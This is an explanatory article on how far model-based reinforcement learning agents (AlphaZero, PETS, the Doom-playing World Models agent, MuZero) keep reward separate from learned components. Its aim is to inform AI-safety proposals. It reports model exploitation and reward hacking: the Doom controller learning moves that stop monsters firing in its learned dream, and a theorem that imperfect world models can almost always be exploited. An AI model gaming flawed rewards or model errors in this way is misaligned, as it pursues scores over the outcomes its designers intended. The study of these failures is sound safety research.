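# How far MuZero, Dreamer and similar model-based agents actually keep reward external

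## What it means to keep reward outside an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act from feedback. After each action, the world it acts on, called the environment, returns a new situation and a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. A model-based agent also has a model that predicts where its actions lead, and it either compares those predictions before acting or practises on them. Some model-based agents have reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, while others play video games from the screen image or control robots.

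Some proposals for safe AI rely on model-based agents whose objective sits in a fixed module, separate from the model that learns. Yann LeCun's "immutable cost module" is the best-known version. People want this separation because they could inspect the objective to see what the agent optimises, and no amount of learning could change it. Engineers have now built many model-based agents, so one can check whether the separation exists in each system by finding where it gets its reward number. This first requires some vocabulary and a decision about what "outside" means, because researchers use the idea in two different ways.

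### Rewards, models and gradients

Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate the set-up with a robot arm that picks up objects and places them elsewhere. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, they suggest a reward of +1 for each object placed, minus a small amount for jerky movement. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and the reward signal is the stream of numbers the agent receives while it works. As long as the arm only acts, the difference hardly matters, because the signal is just the function's output.

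A policy is the learned rule that maps a situation to an action. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount γ that shrinks the later ones: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … In an example from Murphy's (2024) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1.0 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. While a reward covers a single step, a value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of the whole return from a given state.

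A world model is a learned network that predicts what follows from an action. Researchers disagree about whether reward belongs in it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes the classical model as having two components, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) treats predicting states as essential and predicting reward as optional. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens et al., 2020) counts the reward function as technically part of the model but sets it aside because it is usually easier to learn, since it adds only one more number to predict.

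Most world models compress each observation into a latent state, a vector of numbers, and predict the next vector rather than the pixels of the next camera image. Zidan and colleagues describe an early system that compressed frames of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. Training, not a programmer, gives the numbers whatever meaning helps the predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". So a programmer who wants to know whether the object is in the bin cannot simply look up a number for that, because there may not be one.

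An agent can generate an imagined rollout, a sequence of predicted future steps, by repeatedly feeding the model's predicted state back into the model with another action. It can use rollouts for planning, by comparing the predicted consequences of several actions when it makes a decision. Or it can train its policy on rollouts and then act without any search. This method is called training in imagination.

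These parts are usually neural networks trained with gradients. Training measures the error in a prediction, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce that error (the gradient), and makes those changes. If two predictions use the same weights, errors in either one will change them. A stop-gradient prevents this by letting a prediction use the shared weights without its errors changing them.

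### Why an imagined future comes without a reward

After acting in a real environment, an agent must continue from whatever state it reaches, whereas a model lets it return to the same state and try something else. Moerland and colleagues treat this as the defining difference between an environment and a model. The reward signal comes from the environment, so it arrives only with a real step. An agent can't get that signal for an imagined plan without carrying the plan out, unless it has a perfect simulator, as in a board game. Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* includes this limit in its definition of a model-based agent, which cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical situations and learns about it only by seeing it in action.

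The reward therefore has to come from something inside the agent. This could be a reward predictor, often called a reward head, whose weights are trained on the rewards the agent has received to estimate the reward of a state or an imagined step. It could also be a copy of the reward function itself, which is code that computes the reward from the predicted state.

A learned reward predictor is the convenient choice. Murphy assumes a known reward function to keep a derivation simple, and notes that learning it as well is "trivial". That is about right as engineering, since it adds one output to an existing network. But the agent then maximises an estimate of reward, which has its own errors.

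The fixed function looks simpler but is often harder to use, because it needs input in the format it was written for. Code that counts objects in a bin works on a list of object positions, so it can't use a latent state made of 32 unlabelled numbers. Someone must either build a decoder that turns the latent state back into positions or an image, or find a rule that makes sense on the raw vector, such as its distance from the vector of a goal picture. Byrnes expects the same problem in far more capable systems, because their world models would by default be a mess of unlabelled items, and somebody would have to define what the agent wants in terms of those items.

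A value function does not get rid of the problem. It is also a learned estimate, and it predicts the reward still to come, not the reward at each step. If the estimated value drops sharply halfway through an imagined rollout, the value function could be inconsistent, or the agent could have collected a large reward on that step and have less to come. As Byrnes points out, an agent needs a separate prediction of the step's reward to tell these apart.

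### Two senses of "external"

In the first sense, which is the textbook one, reward is external because the signal comes from the environment and the agent only learns to predict it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the computation of reward as external even when it runs on hardware inside the robot's own body, because that computation defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may still know exactly how its rewards are computed.

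In the second sense, reward is external because a fixed reward function stands apart from all learned weights and does the scoring of predicted states. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a distinction of this kind. They separate the implemented reward function, typically a computer program, from the reward that the agent observes, and they study agents that judge simulated futures by the function currently in force. (Their aim is to remove any incentive for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward.)

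An agent can keep reward external in the first sense but not the second, as MuZero does. The game supplies a true reward at each step, but Schrittwieser and colleagues use it only as a training target, and the search runs on the model's own estimates. Dreamer 4, which learns its behaviour inside a video-like world model, is a more recent example. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a learned reward head annotates every imagined trajectory, and the policy trains on those annotations.

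Conversely, a reward function can be external even when there is no external reward signal. In the diagram that opens Murphy's overview, the environment sends only observations, and the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with a goal. That reward function is external if a programmer wrote the comparison and training doesn't change it. A few pages later, the same overview has the environment, "as opposed to the agent", send the reward. Both usages are ordinary. So saying that an agent has an "external reward" doesn't specify what scores the futures it imagines, which is what matters for the safety proposals.

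### Five questions for any system

The two senses are still too coarse for comparing real systems, which mix their parts in many ways, so five narrower questions work better.

1. Who writes the reward? If people wrote the rule, or took it from the rules of a game, somebody can read it and argue about it. If a network learned it from examples or human ratings, there is no rule to read, only behaviour to test. A written rule can still be a bad one. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program with a reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

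2. What scores imagined steps? This is the second sense of "external" in the form of a test: either a fixed function does it or a reward predictor does. Many planners do some of each. In the standard formula that Murphy gives for planning over a limited number of steps, the agent adds up the rewards of those steps and then adds a learned value for everything afterwards. Even with a hand-written reward function, then, the separation may reach only as far as the planning horizon.

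3. Do reward errors train the shared model? If yes, the gradient from the reward prediction reshapes the weights that represent and predict states, and what the agent can represent comes to depend on what earned reward. If no, then either there is no reward predictor, or it has weights of its own, or a stop-gradient shields the model. The effect can be large. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a system that trains robot policies inside a learned video model, lost about 30% on a measure of how well its generated video matched reality when its builders removed the reward head. In that case the reward errors had made the world model better. The dependence is there all the same.

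4. Can someone swap the reward without retraining? If yes, a programmer can hand the agent a new function and it will plan for the new task at once, with the same world model. If no, the new task calls for fresh reward data and more training, at the least of the predictor and often of the policy and critic too. Zidan and colleagues say that a world model can "in principle" be paired with new rewards. A good deal hangs on that phrase, since a latent state that formed around the old reward may have dropped exactly what the new one needs.

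5. Does the reward stay fixed? If yes, the same state gets the same score on the first day of training and on the last. A predictor that is still learning fails this by construction. One that its builders have frozen passes, even though nobody wrote it. A "no" need not be a defect, either: Everitt and colleagues allow for reward processes that let the user update the function, and a user who has made a mistake will want that.

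### Three plans, two kinds of agent

The robot arm from earlier gets a reward of 0.1 for each part that ends up in a bin, and it has three plans. Plan A places ten parts, for a true reward of 1.0. Plan B places nine, for 0.9. Plan C sweeps the whole pile towards the bin, but only two parts fall in, for 0.2, and the rest heap up against the outside.

Suppose first that the world model predicts all three outcomes correctly. One agent scores them with a reward predictor. In the predictor's training data, parts close to the bin nearly always came with high reward, so it learned to respond to closeness. As a result, it overrates plan C by 1.1. A second agent scores the same predicted states with a fixed function that counts the parts in the bin and multiplies the count by 0.1.

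| Plan | True reward | Reward predictor | Fixed function, states correct | Fixed function, state wrong for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The agent with the predictor chooses C, expects 1.3 and gets 0.2. The agent with the fixed function chooses A and gets 1.0.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the predictor had underrated plan C by 1.1, C would have scored −0.9, the agent would have picked plan A, and the error would have gone unnoticed. Overrating C also does no harm until the error exceeds 0.8, the gap between C and A. Because planning picks the plan with the highest score, it favors plans that are overrated, and the more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to come across a large overestimate. This is called model exploitation, where a plan scores well in the learned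 model because of the model's errors but does badly in the real environment.

If the world model is wrong instead, and predicts that the sweep in plan C will tip twelve parts into the bin, the fixed function counts twelve and returns 1.2, as the last column shows. The function has correctly scored an outcome that will not happen. The agent chooses C and gets 0.2, the same as the agent with the faulty predictor.

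If the arm actually carries out the sweep, the environment returns 0.2, which can correct the predictor, and the camera shows two parts in the bin, which can correct the world model. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings and its own imagined rollouts gets neither correction.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, put the two kinds of error into one inequality. Let e be the largest error the learned reward model makes on any single step, and d the largest error in a predicted next state. For a given policy, the gap between its return in the real environment and its return in the learned model is then at most

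e / (1 − γ) + C × d, with C = γR(1 + P) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γF(1 + P))).

F, R and P are the maximum rates at which the next state, the reward and the chosen action can change as their inputs change. The result assumes a deterministic environment and holds only when γF(1 + P) is below 1.

An exact, fixed reward function sets e to zero, which removes the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With γ = 0.9, R = 1, and F and P both 0.5, a reward error of 0.01 per step can shift the return by up to 0.1, while a state error of 0.01 can shift it by up to about 0.42. These upper bounds are loose. Timor and colleagues found that the bound held in all 525 of their test cases, but the typical real gap was around a sixty-fifth of it. The formula is more useful for showing that R, the steepness of the reward function, multiplies the effect of state errors. A hand-written rule that jumps from 0 to 1 at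 a sharp threshold can therefore turn a slight misprediction of where a part will land into a large error in the score.

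## AlphaZero, PETS and World Models plan with a reward written by people

A hand-written reward function needs input in the format its programmer expected, and three well-known systems provide it in different ways. AlphaZero plans with the actual rules of a board game. PETS, a robot controller, predicts states in which every number has a fixed meaning. The World Models agent that learned to play a level of the video game Doom predicts one labelled event, its own death. People wrote the reward for all three, but the systems differ greatly in how much of the scoring that reward does.

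### AlphaZero: exact results, estimated positions

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess, shogi and Go from the rules of each game, without any human games. AlphaZero receives a reward only at the end of a game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Captures earn nothing, so it can't collect reward by taking pieces while losing the game, as Sutton and Barto warn a chess program might if captures were rewarded. The engineers added one rule of their own, stopping chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and counting them as draws.

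AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result. To choose a move, the program runs a tree search, with 800 simulated lines of play per search during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and favours moves with few visits so far, a high probability and a high average value. The rules determine the position after each move. If the simulation stops at an unfinished position, v becomes its score. If it reaches checkmate or a draw, the rules determine the score instead. The program then updates the average value of every move along the way. After the last simulation, it favours the moves with the most visits.

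Suppose four simulations pass through the same knight move by White. Three stop at unfinished positions, which the network values at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for White. The fourth ends with White checkmated, which scores −1. The knight move's average value is now 0.05, calculated from three estimates and one exact score.

| Number in the search | Source | Exact or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move | Rules | Exact |
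| Probability of a move | Network | Learned |
| Score of a finished game | Rules | Exact |
| Score of an unfinished position | Network | Learned |
| Average value of a move | Mean of both kinds of score | Mixed |
| Visits to a move | A count that depends on the learned probabilities and the averages | Mixed |

In the opening, checkmate lies beyond the reach of almost every simulation, so nearly all the scores are learned. The written reward acts mainly through training. After each game, AlphaZero compares its estimates with the true result z and adjusts its weights θ to reduce

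(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls v towards the result. The second pulls the move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

Since v is an estimate, the search could favor positions whose values are overestimated, as the robot arm did with plan C. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging reduces this risk. Traditional chess engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and so carries the largest errors up to the move being considered. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel.

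Stockfish, the chess engine that AlphaZero played against, scored unfinished positions with readable features that people had designed, such as material and king safety. AlphaZero replaced these with a network whose scoring nobody could read. It was the stronger program, losing none of their 100 games even though it searched only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

### PETS: a written rule applied to predicted states

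PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling") learns only how the state changes after an action. It has no reward predictor, learned value function or policy. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) built it to control simulated robots and describe it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

PETS starts with one trial of random actions. It trains five networks on the results, each on its own random resample of the data. Then, at every time step, it proposes many action sequences and predicts each one's outcome 20 times over, drawing on the different networks. It applies the given reward function r to every predicted state, so that a sequence a scores

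Σₜ (1/20) Σₚ r(sₜᵖ, aₜ),

where sₜᵖ is the state at step t in prediction p. The planner samples new sequences close to the best ones, repeats this a few times, carries out only the first action of the winner, and plans again from wherever the robot ends up.

All this depends on states with a fixed meaning. In the cart-pole task, where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, the state has four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. A rule that rewards an upright pole can be applied to a predicted angle as easily as to a measured one. The same holds for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose state has 17 numbers.

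Chua and colleagues treat the reward r as given in all four of their tasks (cart-pole, half-cheetah, and reaching and pushing with a robot arm). They do not print the formulas for r, but their algorithm almost certainly does not learn it, because the records it stores for training contain only a state, an action and the next state, with no rewards to learn from.

*MBRL-Lib* (Pineda, Amos and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library for model-based agents that lets the user either supply a reward function or turn on a setting called "learned_rewards". The setting is on in its example for Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 numbers in its state, and the network has 12 outputs, the extra one being the reward. This setting moves the reward inside the model, because errors in predicting the reward now train the same weights that predict the robot's motion.

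*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced a rival method called MBPO, lists a given reward function as "privileged information" that MBPO does without. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) still gave the known reward to PETS, and also gave it to MBPO in place of its learned one.

An advantage of a separate reward is that people can change it. Chua and colleagues call the dynamics model "reward-independent", and two later projects relied on this. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses PETS to plan with the reward model most recently fitted to human feedback. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains the dynamics model once, on random flight data, and keeps it fixed while the reward changes.

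They note that they could do so because of the particular dynamics of their aircraft environment. Ordinary PETS collects almost all its data while pursuing one reward, so its model becomes accurate in the states it visits during that pursuit. A model trained only on a half-cheetah running may predict a backflip badly. The reward therefore influences the model through the choice of data, even though no gradient passes from the reward to the model.

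In fewer than 100 trials, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard method without a world model, on all four tasks. On the half-cheetah it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO. The version with a single network and no measure of uncertainty did worst, which fits the worry about model exploitation. With five networks, a plan that looks good only because one network is wrong will score badly when the other four predict its outcome.

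### World Models: the agent that stopped the monsters from firing

Doom gives an agent only pictures, so a programmer can't write a rule about joint angles. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which predates the survey of the same name, builds an agent from three parts trained one after another. An encoder compresses each frame into a latent state. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, predicts the next latent state. A very small controller, with about a thousand weights, picks the action.

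World Models first tests its agent on a car-racing game. The encoder and the recurrent network were trained without rewards. Only the controller was trained with them, and it trained in the real game, so no imagined steps had to be scored. The agent averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the task.

The second experiment used VizDoom, a research version of Doom, and a level in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The level has no explicit reward, so Ha and Schmidhuber defined it as the number of time steps the agent stays alive, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as a solution. This time the controller trained entirely inside the learned game, which they call a dream. The latent state is 64 unlabelled numbers, none of which is defined as "alive", so they also trained the recurrent network to predict death, and ended the dream whenever the predicted probability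 passed 50%. They could then easily compute the reward by counting the steps until the dream ended.

In early runs the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters from firing. In other cases it moved in a way that made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The recurrent network had learned from 10,000 games of random play, and the controller had reached situations that those games did not cover. The controller also had access to the network's entire hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see the game engine's internal memory.

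To address this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the dream less predictable. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over next states, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program samples from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the dream | Steps survived in the real game |
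|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the controller with a nearly perfect dream score did slightly worse than chance. Choosing a temperature by dream scores alone would have meant picking the worst of the five. Finding that 1.15 was best required tests in the real game, and even there the results varied widely between trials.

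The reward rule was sound throughout, because the designers wanted survival and the program counted it correctly. But it counted survival in a game where the monsters did not shoot, just as the fixed function for the robot arm correctly counted twelve parts that would never land in the bin. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the game case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

### The five questions for the three systems

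| Question | AlphaZero | PETS | Doom agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reward? | People: the rules of the game and a length limit | People: a function of state and action | People: one point per step survived |
| What scores imagined steps? | The rules for finished games, a learned value for the rest | The written function alone | The written count, using a learned prediction of death |
| Do reward errors train the shared model? | No, since the model is the rules | No, since it predicts no rewards | Partly: errors in predicting death do |
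| Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | No | Yes, where the model is accurate enough | No |
| Does the reward stay fixed? | The rules do, the learned value does not | Yes | Yes |

AlphaZero fails the fourth question because of its value network, v. If someone changed the goal to getting checkmated, the search would immediately score finished games correctly, but v would still give high values to positions that are good in ordinary chess until it was retrained on new games.

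The Doom agent keeps reward partly external because the same recurrent network predicts death and the next latent state, so errors in predicting death also change the weights used to predict everything else. The encoder isn't affected because its training had already finished. The agent also can't use a new reward immediately. It doesn't plan, so its controller would have to be retrained, and a reward for standing on the left of the room would need another labelled prediction.

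Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need a model that also predicts reward. Their encoder, which learned without any reward, reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls in detail but missed road tiles that mattered in the car race. They thought training it together with a reward prediction might focus it on what is relevant to the task, but that it might then not work for a new task without retraining. The first three Dreamer agents train their encoders this way, and MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also predicts its own rewards.

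Of the three, PETS separates the reward from the learned model most cleanly. The tradeoff is that it needs measured states with known meanings, and it ignores rewards beyond its planning horizon because it has no learned value function to estimate them.

### Why an imperfect model can almost always be exploited

The Doom agent failed with a sound reward and a flawed model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general theory of this failure. Take one reward function and two transition models, the real one T and the learned one T′, and let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. The two models are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

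J(π) > J(π′) under T, but J(π′) > J(π) under T′.

The learned model puts two policies in the wrong order. For example, the robot arm's plan A actually scores 1.0 and its plan C 0.2, but in the faulty model plan C scores 1.2 and plan A 1.0.

The main theorem shows that this is nearly unavoidable. It excludes pairs of models that rank all policies in the same order, and "trivial" models, in which every policy earns the same. For any other pair, a reversal exists as long as the available policies include some policy and all slight variations on it.

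The proof uses small changes to a policy. At any policy, each model has a direction of change that raises the return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small step raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after that step form a reversed pair. If the directions instead agree throughout a region of policies, the two models must rank all policies the same way. This is because, with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions agreement in one region extends to all policies. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not rule out reversed pairs, because the theorem covers those sets too.

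The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not that an agent will find it or that the loss will be large. The definition also leaves out failures in which a model gives almost every policy the same score. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the dream failed to fire whatever the agent did. Almost every policy got a perfect score, so the dream was close to a trivial model and misranked few policies, but the resulting agent was still useless.

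Skalse and colleagues (2022) give a matching definition of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward and badly on the intended one. Their definition keeps one transition model and compares two reward functions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. For any two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order, one can construct a second reward function that produces the same wrong preference in the real environment. This is awkward for a proposal that keeps the reward in a separate module, because someone could inspect the module, find the right reward function, and still have an agent that prefers the worse of two policies, just as if the function were wrong.

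A wrong reward function can cause mistakes that no wrong prediction could cause. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing the left button and another rewards pressing the right one. An agent with the wrong function will press the wrong button. Because the reward depends only on the press, no error about what happens afterwards could cause that mistake.

When the agent has only a finite list of policies, mild conditions guarantee that some imperfect substitute for the reward function is safe to optimise, but the same conditions don't guarantee this for transition models. However, the counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so no model could be exploited there. Whether better conditions exist is an open question.

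Since reversals are so hard to rule out, the paper also asks when they stay small. Let ε be the size of reversal that a designer can tolerate, so that only reversals larger than ε in both models count. Let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, on a scale from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

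H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.0001 raises H to 101, so a horizon about nine times as long requires a model a hundred times as accurate. AlphaZero has δ = 0, so its horizon can be any length, and all its errors are in the learned value.

The formula gives the tightest limit that holds in every case, but in most cases the reversals are smaller. In one small example with a horizon of 10 steps, the limit was 8.79 and the largest actual reversal was 0.66. The theory also assumes finitely many states, so it does not strictly cover the continuous joint angles that PETS uses.

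### RENEW: repairing the model by asking what looks real

If the model is at fault, one can try to fix the model and leave the reward alone. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, do this with human judgements in mind. Few people can demonstrate expert driving, but nearly everyone can see that a car should not pass through a wall. Their method shows a judge two imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic. Training then adjusts the model so that it gives the preferred one a higher probability. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two transitions, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is

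1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)).

Asking a judge which imagined route is more realistic, rather than more successful, keeps the task's reward out of the model's training and avoids reinforcing the model's errors. Suppose one route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three by cutting through a wall. A judge asked to pick the more successful route might choose the second, and training on that answer would reinforce the model's mistake about walls.

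Answers of this kind carry little information, and without targeting, the method needed about a million of them to match what a model learns from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore trains three copies of the model and directs most of its questions to situations where the copies disagree. The table shows the percentage of maze transitions that a pretrained model predicted correctly before and after 1,600 answers.

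| Maze size | Before repair | Untargeted questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, untargeted questions made the pretrained model worse, while RENEW cut its error by about a third. RENEW's advantage was less reliable in two continuous control tasks. Untargeted questions beat it in both under the settings that gave the lowest errors.

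In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics gave all the answers, without noise, and no people took part. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and disagreement between the copies, but did not train an agent in the repaired model to see whether it still found something to exploit.

The safe-horizon formula is a reason to want that test, because it depends on the model's single worst prediction, while the table reports averages. In a maze where every move has only one possible outcome, a model that is certain of the wrong outcome for even one move has δ = 1, and H shrinks to 1 + ε, barely more than one step. A model that predicts 97% of transitions correctly may still predict that the agent can walk through a wall, and a planner that searches for short routes is likely to use that error.

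## MuZero plans with rewards it predicts itself

AlphaZero had the rules of each game, so it could look up the result of a finished game. Its successor, MuZero, isn't given the rules and learns a model of each game from play. This also made it usable on Atari video games, where the agent observes only the screen and collects points throughout the game. Because MuZero searches with this learned model, every score in its search is a prediction, including the rewards.

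### Three functions and one loss

MuZero, as Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it, consists of three neural networks that train together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state s⁰.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward r and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action, p, and a value v.

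On Atari, h takes the last 32 frames and their accompanying actions and outputs a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. Planning then uses no further images, as g moves from one hidden state to the next and f evaluates each one.

MuZero stores the games it plays, including the rewards they paid and the results of its searches. A training step picks a moment from a stored game, and h encodes it. Then g runs through the next five actions that the agent actually took, which gives five predicted rewards and five more hidden states. For all six states, f outputs a value and a set of action probabilities. Training compares these predictions with targets from the stored game and adjusts all the weights θ to reduce

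Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²,

where k counts the steps and each ℓ measures one kind of error. The target for the predicted reward r is u, the reward the game paid. The target for the probabilities p is π, which reflects how often the original search visited each action. The target for the value v is z. On Atari, z adds up the next ten real rewards and the search's own estimate of everything after them. In board games, z is simply the final result.

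Suppose the game gave one point on the third of the five steps, and g predicted only 0.4 for that step. Training propagates the error back through three uses of g and then into h. This changes how MuZero predicts the next state and encodes the screen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the method this way. Its simplified code gives the reward, value and policy errors a weight of 1.0 each and includes no other training signal.

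### A search with no true reward in it

To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, with 50 simulations on Atari and 800 in board games. Each simulation passes through hidden states that g produced. If it ends after n steps, its return is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿvₙ.

The search keeps an average return Q for each action. After a single one-step simulation, Q is the predicted reward plus the discounted predicted value, r + γv. The table shows three simulations with invented predictions and MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997.

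| Simulation | Actions | Predicted rewards | Predicted value at the end | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.988 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 4.9 | 4.885 |
| 3 | Left, left | 1.0, then 0 | 3.0 | 3.982 |

After two simulations, moving left is ahead. The third goes one step deeper and lowers the average for left to 4.485, so right takes the lead. All the rewards here came from g, and the values from f. If the real game gives no reward for moving left, the agent can find that out only by making the move.

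MuZero's search does not detect when a game has ended. Even at checkmate it uses the network's predicted value, v, and it can continue past that point. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same value. The rules restrict the search only at its first move, where the program removes illegal options. Deeper in the tree, MuZero relies on the network having learned that illegal moves never occur.

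Atari needs one more adjustment, because some games pay single points and others pay thousands. MuZero compresses each reward x with the formula

sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001x),

which turns a reward of 100 into about 9.15. The network then spreads its prediction over 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300, so the target 9.15 becomes a weight of 0.85 on 9 and 0.15 on 10. Before the search uses a prediction, the program reverses the compression. The scaling therefore changes how training weighs errors of different sizes, but not what the agent tries to maximise.

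Board games don't need the reward predictor. They give no reward until the end, and the value target already contains the result, so Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward error out of the loss. In Go, MuZero therefore plans entirely with predicted values. It still slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. On Atari, its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester.

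### A world model shaped by its objective

MuZero's world model is trained only to predict rewards, values and action probabilities. Its loss doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the screen or match the next real state. Values are sums of rewards, and the action probabilities come from a search for high returns, so all three targets depend on the objective. MuZero's model therefore depends more on reward than a robot arm's would if a reward predictor were attached to an otherwise independent world model.

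If a bird crosses the background of a game and never affects the score, MuZero's loss does not train the hidden state to represent it. The hidden state may still happen to encode the bird. But if someone later offered points for following the bird, a new reward predictor attached to the old hidden state might lack the information it needs to predict those points.

The theory behind such models is called value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state from one step of reward and the value of wherever that step leads:

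(T v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ].

Here E is the average over the actions a that a policy π might take and the next states s′ that might follow. Given a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V, a model is value equivalent to the environment if both give the same update for every policy in Π and every function in V.

Suppose a door leads to a red room, but the model predicts a blue one. Going through the door gives no immediate reward, and every function in V gives both rooms a value of 2. With γ = 0.9, the update is 1.8 for either room, so the model is value equivalent even though it predicts the wrong room. If the reward then changes so that the red room is worth 5, the correct update is 4.5. The model still predicts the blue room and gives 1.8, so it is no longer accurate enough.

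Grimm and colleagues present this tolerance as an advantage, because a model with limited capacity can use it for what matters to the task. But it also makes the reward hard to swap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the set of equivalent models shrinks as Π and V grow, until only the true dynamics remain. A world model that has to work with any reward a programmer might write needs a very large V, so it has to be close to correct about everything.

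*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) brings the definition closer to MuZero's training by dropping the set V and requiring a model to give the true long-run value of each policy in Π. A simplified form of MuZero's loss sets an upper limit on how far a model falls short of this requirement. A model with zero loss would therefore be equivalent, but real training never reduces the loss to zero.

### Testing the model on plans it has not practised

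In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how closely MuZero's predicted rewards match the real ones. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on Atari Breakout. For a real state and a sequence of actions, they added up the discounted rewards the environment gave and compared the total with the sum of the rewards g predicted. This comparison leaves out the value function, so it tests the predicted rewards directly.

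Predictions over a few steps were almost exact for the policy that had collected the training data. Errors grew with the number of steps, even within the five or ten steps covered in training, so MuZero's model wasn't fully value equivalent even for that policy.

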